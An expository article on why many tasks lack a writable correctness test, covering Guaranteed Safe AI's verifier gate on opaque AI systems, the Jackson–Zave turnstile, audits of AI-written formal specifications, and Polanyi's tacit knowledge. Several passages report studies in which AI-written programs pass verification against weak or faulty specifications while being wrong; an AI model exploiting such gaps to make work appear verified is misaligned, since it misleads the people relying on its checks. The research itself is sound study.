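# Tacit, open-textured and evolving requirements: why many tasks lack a correctness test that can be written down

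## What has to be written down before an artifact can be checked

In software engineering, a specification is a written statement of what an artifact, such as a program or a plan, must do. A formal specification is written in logic, executable code or another language exact enough for a computer to test or prove whether the artifact meets it. The subject is old, but it has become more pressing because AI systems now write code faster than people can review it, and because some researchers hope that checking an AI system's output can replace trusting the system itself.

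Checking an artifact depends on someone being able to write down what would count as correct. A list of numbers has been sorted correctly if the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. Nobody has such conditions for a fair work rota or a tactful letter, so a checker has nothing to check them against.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that share three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system, or a particular output, satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Ideally it provides a proof that outsiders can audit, but a reliable upper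 bound on the probability of a violation also qualifies. The paper uses "safety" broadly, to cover the most important specifications of correct behaviour.

One example is translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave equivalently to the old one and to contain no security flaws of certain listed classes. The world model constrains the program's inputs and describes what an attacker can and cannot do. A large language model writes the translation, and nobody has to understand how it did so.

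No output takes effect until the verifier has approved it, so people ask an AI system for something that can be checked before it is used. The operator of an electrical grid, for example, would ask for a control program or a schedule, together with evidence that it meets the specification, rather than give the system direct control. This is attractive because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so the system that searches for the proof can remain opaque.

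The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A plan correctly proved safe in the model is then safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and the plan has a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%.

A later defence of the approach, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, recommends it for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It does not recommend the approach for chatbots, arguing that natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. The original paper's examples are broader and include a household robot that must clean rooms and adapt to a person's special needs while "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The paper lists this requirement under "Specification", as it does the equivalence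 of two programs, but no verifier could take it as input in that form. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague predicate, with edge cases on which people disagree. Whether safety alone is easier to specify than everything people want is disputed.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme that grew out of these ideas. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on such a checking gate less likely than before, and directs the funding to tools that let many AI agents produce verified artifacts. Ammann argues that as the proving scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit carefully.

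### The turnstile at the zoo

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates the different roles of specifications and assumptions with a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo has already bought the mechanism, which has a rotating barrier, a coin slot and a lock, and a programmer must write the software that controls it.

The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter. These are requirements: conditions that someone wants to hold in the world, whether or not anyone has written them down. They concern visitors and money, and would make sense if the zoo employed a guard and owned no computer. Payments need not alternate with entries, because a teacher may want to put in thirty coins and then send the class through. So the first requirement comes down to a comparison of two running totals:

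entries ≤ coins

The software cannot enforce this directly. It receives a signal when someone inserts a coin and another when someone pushes the barrier to its halfway position, and it can send signals that lock or unlock the barrier. It gets no signal when a person enters, and it cannot make anybody pay. A specification for the software may therefore mention only events at the software's boundary, and may constrain only those that the software controls.

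Facts about the surroundings bridge the gap. On this turnstile a visitor cannot enter without first pushing, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one has entered. It follows that the number of entries always equals the number of pushes or falls one short of it:

pushes − 1 ≤ entries ≤ pushes

If the software can keep pushes from exceeding coins, then entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins, which meets the zoo's requirement. The software can do this given the further fact that a locked barrier does not move. Under the specification, it locks the barrier when the pushes have used up the coins and unlocks it when there is an unused coin.

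Even the software's deadline depends on the physical turnstile. Jackson and Zave give the software up to 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier after the push that uses up the last coin. They can allow this long because the turnstile's hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before anyone can push again. With a weaker damper, the same program could meet the same specification and still let two visitors through on one coin.

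Statements of this sort are domain assumptions: they describe the surroundings, and they must be true if meeting the specification is to satisfy the requirement. With W for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the relation is

W, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that one can deduce what stands on its right from what stands on its left. (The letters vary; the 1995 paper has E, for environment, in place of W.) Zave places the mature form of the framework in a 1997 paper with Jackson, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Her summary of its lesson is that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

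If a visitor jumps over the barrier, there are eleven people in the zoo, but the software has received ten coins and ten pushes, has locked and unlocked on time, and has met its specification exactly. The assumption that nobody gets in without pushing has failed, and the deduction fails with it. However, Jackson and Zave define an entry as a visitor pushing the barrier fully home, so on their definition the jumper never "enters" at all. The assumption and the proof then still hold, and the formal version of the requirement is satisfied, even though the zoo has a visitor who has not paid.

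Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, state the missing assumption for a similar barrier at a city park, which is that the fence is too tall for anyone to jump over and too deep to burrow under. They also retell an accident in which an aeroplane overshot the runway because its software prevented the pilot from engaging reverse thrust. The requirement was that reverse thrust be available exactly when the aeroplane was moving on the runway. The software could not sense that, so its designers used pulses from wheel sensors and assumed that the wheels turn whenever the aeroplane moves along the ground. The runway was wet, and the aeroplane slid across the water without its wheels turning.

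Godfrey and colleagues list three remedies for a failed deduction: strengthen the specification, strengthen the knowledge of the surroundings, or weaken the requirement. They do not list more careful programming against the old specification. For the zoo, the obvious remedy is a higher barrier.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that an artifact meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification says what people want. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the software engineer Barry Boehm's version as two questions, "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" The turnstile meets its specification, so the answer to the first question is yes.

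A tool can return a correct answer about a wrong model. In *Validation of Formal Models*, Zave and Nelson used the modelling language Alloy to describe a simple lock meant to let two programs use a shared resource one at a time. Each program raises a flag when it needs the resource and goes ahead once its own flag is the only one up. Alloy's analysis tool reported that the model met three requirements: the programs never use the resource together, the pair never gets stuck, and no program waits forever.

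Yet the lock can get stuck if both programs raise their flags before either goes ahead, because each then waits for the other's flag to come down. The tool did not detect this because the model includes only histories in which another action always follows, so it excludes any that end in a standstill. Zave and Nelson found a different fault as soon as they began to validate the model, which allowed a program to be about to receive the lock and about to release it at the same moment. In their experience, most invalid models come from a poor description of the surroundings.

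Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that they know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure of verification, although the industry verifies its software mainly through code review, automated analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. They trace all the software failures that have contributed to accidents to the validation of requirements and the steps that feed into it. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the hazard posed by a single faulty sensor. Aviation spends heavily on verification, so this record does not show that verification is easy.

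Bloomfield and Rushby consider guaranteed safe AI incomplete for the same reason. They divide critical-system engineering into eight steps and find three of them in the proposal: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements, and verifying. They acknowledge that the rest may be implicit, but the missing steps include hazard analysis and requirements validation, which they rank among the most difficult and failure-prone.

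### What a specification should accept and reject

A specification can be wrong in two directions, even for a two-word request. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, imagines a user who asks an AI system to "remove duplicates" from a list of whole numbers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the system may return [1,2,3,4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1,3,4], dropping every number that occurs more than once. Both readings are reasonable. Language models typically choose the first, and their code looks right to a user who wanted the second.

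Suppose this user did want [1,3,4]. Lahiri expresses this intention as two conditions a computer can check: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. A specification is sound if it accepts every acceptable artifact, and complete if it rejects every unacceptable one. The table shows a few candidate specifications applied to possible results.

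| Specification | [1,3,4] (wanted) | [1,2,3,4] | [1,1,3,4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number appears twice in the result | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Every number in the input is in the result | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Lahiri's two conditions | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Lahiri's two conditions, and no number appears twice in the result | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Requiring only that no number appear twice is sound but very incomplete, since an empty list passes. Requiring that every number in the input appear in the output is unsound, because it rules out the answer the user wanted. Lahiri's conditions are meant to separate the two readings of the request, and they do, but they also accept [1,1,3,4], which contains a duplicate. Adding the ban on repeats excludes that list. The combined specification still accepts [4,3,1], which is a defect only if the user cares about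 order, and the request left that open.

Lahiri describes a way to measure both properties without having any program to hand. One collects inputs with their correct outputs and confirms that the specification accepts them all, which tests soundness. Then one alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. If the altered versions here are [1,2,3,4], [1,3], the empty list and [1,1,3,4], Lahiri's two conditions catch three of the four and score 75% for completeness. The score is only as good as the examples, and a different choice of mistakes would have given a different number. (Writers on world models use "soundness" in another sense, for a model whose every claim about the world is true.)

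All of this assumes that somebody knows [1,3,4] is the right output. An oracle is a test, a reference program, a person or anything else that can determine whether a result is right. Lahiri sees no oracle for the specification itself except the user. One can ask the user, for instance by showing a few tests, and for a list of five numbers the user can answer immediately.

The requirements for other tasks are harder to write down. People may recognise a good result using knowledge they cannot put into words. The definition of a concept such as harm may seem clear until a case arises that it does not settle. Stakeholders may disagree about what the problem is, and even when they agree, their requirements may change once they see and use the product.

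## Where formal specifications exist, and how often they miss the intent

Engineers have written thorough formal specifications for a few kinds of software and proved real programs correct against them. These programs include CompCert, which compiles C into machine code, and seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs from interfering with one another). Mike Dodds, who scopes verification projects for clients of the company Galois, considers these successes unrepresentative. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, he argues that most software has no precise and coherent specification, and that there is reason to believe nobody could write one.

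### Compilers and browsers

According to Dodds, the most useful formal specifications tend to have five traits. Their mathematics is fairly simple. People or tools can reason about the specification in place of the system itself. The system has a clear boundary with its surroundings, and the specification describes what happens there. Designers and users agree that the system ought to match the specification. The specification changes little as the system evolves.

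Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have these traits, and they are where formal verification has succeeded. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and everyone agrees that the machine code should do what the source code describes. Engineers can rewrite much of the compiler's internal code without changing that requirement. Stating it formally still takes an exact account of what C programs do, and Dodds acknowledges that the techniques for such work took half a century to develop.

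Dodds hypothesizes that once a good specification exists, verifying the system is "not difficult, merely expensive". Nobody has verified GCC, a very widely used compiler, because the benefit would not justify the cost. If aliens threatened to destroy humanity unless it produced a verified GCC within a year, Dodds bets that mathematicians could do it for less than the $2.2–2.4 billion spent on one phase of Marvel films. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, nobody would know what to prove.

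Large systems have documentation. Dodds lists design documents, slide decks, user manuals, tests, regulations and sometimes the existing program, when any change to its behaviour counts as an error. Each covers part of the system, and they contradict one another. When Dodds tells a client that a system departs from its specification, the client may reply that the difference does not matter, or that the team changed that behaviour six months ago. Asking clients what they want works little better, because they have often never thought about the situation in question, and any answer has consequences for other situations they have not thought about either. Dodds does not blame negligence, because engineers can build a system without a view of everything it might do, and an informal document can be wrong in places and still help them.

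### The PDF format

Dodds reports that most files in a large collection of PDFs cannot be clearly classed as good or bad, even though the format looks like a much easier case than a browser. PDF has a standard maintained by an industry body, the PDF Association, as well as many programs that read it and an enormous supply of examples. The clearly good files conform closely to the standard, and the clearly bad ones contain deliberate malformations meant to exploit some weakness.

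When a PDF file will not open, people blame the program that reads it rather than the program that created it. Makers of PDF readers therefore have a commercial reason to repair the mistakes in non-standard files. Each maker does this slightly differently, so two programs may interpret the same file differently.

Galois spent several years formalising the PDF format under SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. It worked closely with the PDF Association and built a new language, DaeDaLus. Dodds is proud of the work but says the resulting specification neither describes how real PDF readers behave nor defines how they should. Dodds also sees no clear route to a more rigorous specification that people would accept.

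*Why Don't People Use Formal Methods* treats expense as only a small part of the reason engineers rarely use these methods. The PDF case supports this view. SafeDocs had years of work behind it and the cooperation of the body that maintains the standard, but no agreement about the files already in circulation. Somebody could write strict rules and declare every file that broke them invalid, but a PDF reader that enforced those rules would reject files that its competitors open.

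That finding is still narrower than Dodds's general claim. It shows that no specification can match existing practice while that practice is inconsistent. The designer of a new format, with no old files to support, could start from strict rules. Dodds doubts that building every system this way would pass a cost-benefit test, which is an argument about expense.

A different reply is that a specification need not settle everything. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* gives the example of a request for a miles-to-kilometres converter in a text box on a website. The request leaves open which web framework to use and whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. If the person who asked is happy with whatever program an AI system returns, the request was precise enough. This argument is persuasive for choices the person does not care about, but Dodds's clients may care a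 great deal about a case that has not yet occurred to them.

Even a system that nobody can specify as a whole may have a specification for one of its properties. Dodds gives the example of the Rust programming language, whose built-in checker guarantees that a program written in the safe part of the language makes no memory errors, whatever else the program does.

### Tasks that come with a test

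Mathematics is the clearest case of a task where people already have a way to tell whether a result is right. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both came with versions for Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements, programs and proofs that a computer can check. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement and its definitions express the intended conjecture. But mathematicians had agreed on that conjecture decades earlier, and once a reader has checked the statement, the computer can check the proof.

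An existing program can also serve as a specification. Hobbyists now use AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) attributes the success of AI agents at this work to automatic comparison of the result with the original. Nobody has to describe what the game should do. The original is the standard of correctness, so a faithful reconstruction includes its bugs. The comparison does not help someone who wants a better game decide what "better" means.

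Much programming work falls between these tasks and the browser. It has no original to copy, but somebody can describe the job in a few sentences and recognise some right answers. Several groups have measured how well formal specifications capture the intent of such tasks.

### A valid proof of a weak specification

Researchers found faults in the specifications of verified systems well before language models wrote any. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) studied three formally verified distributed systems. In one of them, IronFleet, the program carried out each request exactly once even if the request arrived twice, but the specification did not require this. Silva, Amaral and colleagues recount in *DafnyCert* (2026) that Fonseca's group disabled the removal of duplicate requests with a small patch, and the damaged program still passed verification. Fonseca and colleagues concluded that formal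 verification needs techniques for testing specifications.

A missing condition can be hard to see even in one line. Specifications of a single function usually have two parts: a precondition, which limits the inputs that the function must handle, and a postcondition, which must be true of its result. Suppose the function should return the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*. A plausible postcondition for the result *r* is

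for every x: x ∈ r → (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

where ∈ means "is in" and → means "if … then". With a = [1,2,3] and b = [2,3,4], the right answer [2,3] passes, and the wrong answer [2,5] fails because 5 is in neither list. So far the specification seems to work.

The empty list also passes. Nothing is in it, so the "if" part is false for every x, and in logic an if-then statement with a false condition is true. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list therefore meets this specification for every pair of lists, and a verifier can prove that it does. The author needed "if and only if":

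for every x: x ∈ r ↔ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

Now the empty list fails, because 2 is in both *a* and *b* but not in *r*. The specification still allows any order and any repeats in *r*. Replacing the arrow with "and" causes the opposite error, because the specification then requires every possible x to be in *r*, *a* and *b*, which no program can achieve.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) shows how software can catch the first error. In its example, a function must decide whether an array is a rotated sorted array, such as [4,1,2,3]. A draft postcondition requires the array to have this property only when the function returns "true", so a function that always returns "false" satisfies it. The paper's system, LeetProof, takes an input with a known answer, here [1,2,3] and "true", and searches at random for another answer that the specification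 accepts. It finds "false" and sends the draft back to the language model for revision.

A specification can be too weak and too strict at once. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examines a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A language model wrote a specification that required a lower-case letter to become some capital, so a program could turn "a" into "Q". The specification gave no required result for capitals, and its precondition excluded "+", which the real function accepts and returns unchanged. The function still passed verification against this specification.

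To test the effect of an incomplete specification, Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, took 16 contest problems with specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and removed or weakened one postcondition in each. Claude Sonnet 5 made three attempts at each problem using the weakened specification. Of the 48 programs, 42 passed verification against that specification, but only 14 passed after Agrawal restored the missing condition. Given the full specification from the start, the model succeeded 44 times. The cuts were severe, since in at least seven problems the missing condition was the only one that related the output to the input. Some of the programs that failed under the restored condition may have been correct, because a failed proof does not establish that a program is wrong.

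### Auditing the specifications themselves

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. An AI system under test must write its own specification from the description, then prove it equivalent to the reference.

Sosso and colleagues gave the problems to three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When an agent could not prove the two specifications equivalent, it had to report whether one was wrong or both were defensible readings of the English. The researchers merged the results of Claude's runs, inspected them and sent every finding to CLEVER's developers, who accepted them all. The reference specification was wrong for 80 of the 161 problems. For 13 more, the description also supported a reading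 that differed from the reference.

Most of the errors, 48 of 80, were mistakes in writing Lean rather than misunderstandings of the task. Fifteen problems had an "and" where the sense required "if … then", as in the impossible version of the common-elements specification, and 12 had symbols that Lean grouped differently than the author intended. The rest were errors of meaning, most often misreadings of the English. Writing and verifying programs exposed only about half of the faulty references. For most of the others, the agents wrote a program and a valid proof that it met the faulty specification.

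CLEVER's scoring understated how well the agents had done. Over three rounds, Claude wrote specifications that passed as admissible readings for 159 of the 161 problems, but it proved equivalence to the reference for only 67. Even a proof of equivalence can be vacuous, because CLEVER's test counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can meet either one. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

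Feng and colleagues report a similarly high success rate for LeetProof, which writes the specification, the program and the proof. They tested its specifications on 188 problems from VERINA, another benchmark with reference specifications in Lean. An AI prover proved 150 of the specifications equivalent to the references, and the researchers compared the other 38 by hand. They attributed 16 differences to errors in the references, 14 to harmless differences in the preconditions and three to ambiguous descriptions. Two specifications were stricter than the task required, and three were wrong.

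Leaving out those last five gives the reported 97.4%. Proof alone supports about 80%, and the rest depends on the researchers' judgement of their own system. That judgement has some outside support, since the VERINA team acknowledged 15 of the 16 reference errors. Random testing removed two of seven faulty specifications that an AI reviewer had passed. The three that remained wrong were too strict in unusual cases, and LeetProof's generated tests did not include any of those cases.

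Harder problems and a fixed set of tests produced lower scores. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked AI agents to write Verus specifications for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. They extended Verus so that a computer could run each specification on concrete cases. Some cases came from the site's official tests. Others came from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs. There were more than 200 cases per problem on average, and a specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on all of them. (Agarwal and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the opposite way round from the definitions given earlier.)

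Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models passed on 21.5–25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Without the cases that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77% instead of 57.8%.

This model could often solve problems that it had specified wrongly. Its failures included 187 problems with a single right answer for each input, and it solved 153 of these in ordinary Python. When it reviewed its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 in which the tests had found an error.

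### Specifications for changes to real software

Contest problems are self-contained and their writers try to state every condition, whereas bug reports are incomplete and not confined to one function. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real Python projects. In one report, a user complains that a histogram's axis does not adjust to fit the whole histogram. The researchers' formal specification requires a box around the plot that contains every point and touches the outermost point on each side.

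To construct such specifications, Ma and colleagues gave an AI agent the correct repair and its accompanying tests. They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 without that help, giving it only the bug report and the project's code. It had to write a specification and a program that satisfied that specification. Three AI auditors looked for flaws in each specification by running trial programs through the verifier. They rejected 39% to 54% of the specifications, depending on which of three verification languages the model used.

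The model specified individual functions fairly well. On average, auditors found that only about 4% of the specifications were too weak to exclude a faulty version of a function they covered, and that 13% conflicted with the function's intended behaviour. The main problem was that 42.5% of the specifications covered too few functions. A repair often spans several functions and files, so a program could satisfy the specification while behaving wrongly in a part the model had left out.

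Because of these omissions, the model did not benefit from verification. Without writing a specification, it repaired 85.0% of the bugs, as measured by hidden tests. When it first wrote its own specification and verified a program against it, it repaired between 83.8% and 85.6%. With the researchers' specification, it repaired between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of this gain came from the specification showing which functions needed attention, but most of it remained when Ma and colleagues compared these results with runs in which they gave the model only that information.

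This kind of specification could not capture some changes. Ma and colleagues' method failed in all three languages on 22 of 266 larger Python tasks. Most of those 22 tasks only renamed or moved code, so a precondition and postcondition could not distinguish the old program from the new one.

### Why the rates differ

Two further audits produced the worst figures. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 verified specifications for Java methods, 95% of them written by language models and the rest by two older tools. Of the collection, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 1,888 cases the output was the program without any specification, which the verifier accepted because there was nothing to disprove. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications both accepted most correct results and rejected most altered ones. Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 verified methods in Dafny, a programming language with a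 built-in verifier, and found that 3,323 of the specifications, or 85%, allowed more than one result for the same input.

The table sets the audits side by side.

| Audit | What the auditors examined | What counted as failure | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 188 specifications that LeetProof wrote from English | Departure from the intent, after proof and inspection | 3% |
| Feng and colleagues | 161 CLEVER entries | A defect that random testing revealed | 11% |
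| Sosso and colleagues | The same 161 entries | An error in the reference that CLEVER's authors accepted | 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Specifications for 581 contest problems | A wrong verdict on any test case | 22% (best model) to 79% |
| Ma and colleagues | Specifications for 500 bug reports | Rejection by most of three AI auditors | 39–54% |
| Misu and colleagues | 14,936 verified Java specifications | Rejecting too many correct results or accepting too many wrong ones | 64% |
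| Silva and colleagues | 3,910 verified Dafny specifications | More than one permitted result | 85% |

Feng and colleagues found 18 defects in CLEVER (11%), while Sosso and colleagues found 80 flawed references (50%). Feng and colleagues ran random tests on inputs that the benchmark supplied. Such tests can reveal that a specification permits a second result on those inputs, but can miss errors that appear only on others. Sosso and colleagues compared each reference with an independently written specification and investigated whenever they could not prove the two equivalent. Much of the gap therefore comes from how thoroughly the auditors checked. *VerusEval* (2026) notes more generally that concrete examples can expose a wrong specification but cover only the behaviour they sample, while an AI judge's opinion is easy to obtain but cannot establish a logical relation.

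The definition of a fault matters even more for the 85%. Silva and colleagues set aside the English description and check only whether the specification determines a single result. One of their examples counts the rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification. That specification is clearly useless, but a request for any route between two towns should allow several answers, and a specification that allows only one may allow the wrong one.

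Their sample also contained many weak specifications by design, because most of it came from VeriEquivBench, for which a language model was asked to write a strong and a weak specification for each task. In the other source, people had judged each specification. Of its 218 methods, 51 (23%) had weak specifications, including 19 that the judges had labelled strong. The language model's labels were much less reliable. In files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak.

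Misu and colleagues gave models yet another task, which was to work out a specification from a program's code with the names removed and no description of what the program was for. Some of the models were old, including GPT-4o. Two software experts rated 100 of the specifications by hand, and the automatic measure agreed with their overall verdict on 67, so the 64% is a rough estimate.

LeetProof had the easiest conditions, because its problems were small and came with English descriptions, and the system could revise a draft after a failed check. Neither its 3% nor Silva and colleagues' 85% is a general error rate for formal specifications. The most informative comparison is between LeetProof and the bug reports of Ma and colleagues, because both gave a capable model an English description and the intent was known. The failure rate was 3% for one small function and around 44% for a large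 project, although different models and stricter auditors account for some unknown part of the difference.

The number of errors varies between studies, but most of them make the specification too weak. Of the 34 defects that Feng and colleagues found in the two Lean benchmarks, 28 were postconditions that allowed too much. Ma and colleagues mostly found that required behaviour was missing. Engineers have a good chance of noticing a specification that is too strict, because correct programs fail to meet it. They are more likely to miss one that is too weak, because it makes the proof easier and the verifier's output may show no sign of a problem.

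Tools can detect some of this weakness without being given the intent. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) describes a tool that traces which lines of a program a proof depends on, since a line the proof never uses may do something the specification doesn't constrain. In a test on 252 Dafny programs that people had already judged, about one in ten of the specifications the tool classed as strong were weak, because a proof can use every line of a program and still leave the result partly open.

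To find the remaining errors, auditors needed independent evidence of what the task required. Agarwal and colleagues had the contest site's tests, Ma and colleagues had the project developers' repairs, and Sosso and colleagues could ask the people who wrote the benchmark. For a browser feature that nobody has built yet, the only such evidence may be what its future users know, and they may never have put it into words.

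## Knowledge that people can use but not state

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but do not, or cannot, put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with its best-known summary, that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi wrote about scientific discovery, but the idea also applies to software, because someone who recognises a good result without knowing how they do it cannot write down the condition for a checker to test.

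### From the parts to the whole

A person first using a stick to feel their way in the dark notices it jerking against their palm. With practice, they stop noticing the jerks and feel the objects at the far end. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, describes this as attending from one thing to another. The person has "focal" awareness of the object and only "subsidiary" awareness of the jerks, which they rely on without focusing on them. Focusing on such details can disrupt the activity that relies on them. A pianist who concentrates on their fingers, for example, may be unable to play. Some of the things we rely on, such as the movements of the eye muscles that help us judge distance, never reach awareness at all.

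Recognising a face works in the same way. Polanyi (1962) points out in *Tacit Knowing* that any description we can give of a person usually fits millions of other people, although we could tell that person from all of them at a glance. As a specification, such a description is sound but far from complete. The British police of the time had witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and even this was only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking about.

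Medical students need weeks to learn to see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Polanyi argues that a teacher can pass on knowledge without being able to state it, by pointing at examples and leaving the student to discover what they have in common. A student who succeeds can then recognise disease, but is no better able than the teacher to say how.

Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary found in an experiment that people can use a rule without being aware of it. They showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but could not identify those syllables. Another psychologist disputed the result for several years before accepting it in 1960. The experiment does not show that nobody can write the rule down, since the experimenters had a list of the syllables.

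### A formula for the bicycle

Polanyi's most famous example is the cyclist, who keeps their balance without knowing how, or while holding a quite mistaken theory of it. Polanyi then supplies a theory. When the bicycle tips, the rider must steer into a curve on the side towards which it is tipping, and the radius *r* of that curve should obey

r ∼ v²/α

where *v* is the speed, α is the angle of imbalance and ∼ means "is proportional to". The relation follows from the mechanics of a steady turn. Gravity pulls a leaning bicycle further over, while travelling round a curve tends to throw it upright. The two effects cancel when tan α = v²/(g·r), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a small angle in radians this gives r ≈ v²/(g·α). A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second and leaning by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, needs a curve with a radius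 of roughly 25 metres. At twice the speed the radius is four times as large.

Nobody learns to ride from this formula. A beginner would have to measure the lean, work out the radius and turn the handlebars before falling. Even if told the right radius in time, the beginner would still need to know how to move their hands and weight to produce that curve, which the formula does not cover. Polanyi compares using the formula to learning a driving manual by heart. The manual becomes useful only as the learner works out in practice what it refers to, and by then the learner has largely stopped thinking about the manual.

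Simpler instructions can fail too. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes Destin, an expert cyclist whose friends gave him a bicycle geared so that the front wheel turned the opposite way from the handlebars. One sentence describes the change completely, but he needed eight months of daily practice to ride the bicycle.

In *Tacit knowledge*, Gourlay (2005) argues that Polanyi was "completely wrong" about how cyclists keep their balance. He cites a 1988 study of the marks that wet tyres leave on dry ground, which show that a rider entering a turn quickly first steers slightly the other way. But Polanyi's formula is about recovering from a tilt, so evidence about starting a turn does not settle the matter. Gourlay's stronger, more general objection is that calling a skill "tacit knowledge" may only relabel the problem, and that some theories of movement explain coordination through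 the physics of the body in its surroundings, with no stored rule. The dispute matters little to someone who wants a specification, because asking the cyclist will not produce a rule, whether or not the cyclist has a hidden one.

An engineer can still specify a robot that rides a bicycle. The robot must cross a yard with only the bicycle's tyres touching the ground, and a checker can test that without knowing how the robot balances. A task can therefore have a good specification even when the knowledge of how to do it is tacit. A specification is hard to write when the judgement of the result is tacit, as it is in recognising a face or reading an X-ray.

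### Secrets, bodies and customs

People fail to write things down for different reasons, some easier to remove than others. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins found examples in the 1970s while studying British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and those who succeeded had all learned something essential through personal contact. In principle, people can state such knowledge, at least a bit at a time. A criterion that depends on it is missing only because nobody has asked the right question, so interviews may be enough to recover the criterion.

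In the laser story, the electrical properties of one lead turned out to matter, and scientists who copied an existing design got a suitably short lead without knowing that its length was important. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins, objects that this cannot be tacit knowledge, because nobody knew it. The objection seems right, and it means that a working design can depend on a condition that no interview would have revealed.

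Somatic knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Riders cannot state it, but scientists may be able to model it by observing them. Experimenters recorded blindfolded riders on a bicycle altered so that it no longer steadied itself, and found that they balanced mainly by turning the handlebars to follow, after a slight delay, the rate at which the bicycle was tipping. Collins suggests that a robot with fast enough reactions might be able to ride using Polanyi's formula. Anyone writing a criterion that depends on somatic knowledge therefore needs measurements of what people do, and people's own explanations may be of little use.

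Collective knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one of its members. Riding in traffic requires it, because the rider has to understand what other road users expect. So does using a language, since what counts as our language "is not up to any individual" and depends on how its speakers change it, as Collins writes in a passage quoted on the blog Knowledge Problem (2010). Collins says nobody can foresee how to make collective knowledge explicit by small steps from what we know now, but he does not claim that it will stay unwritten forever.

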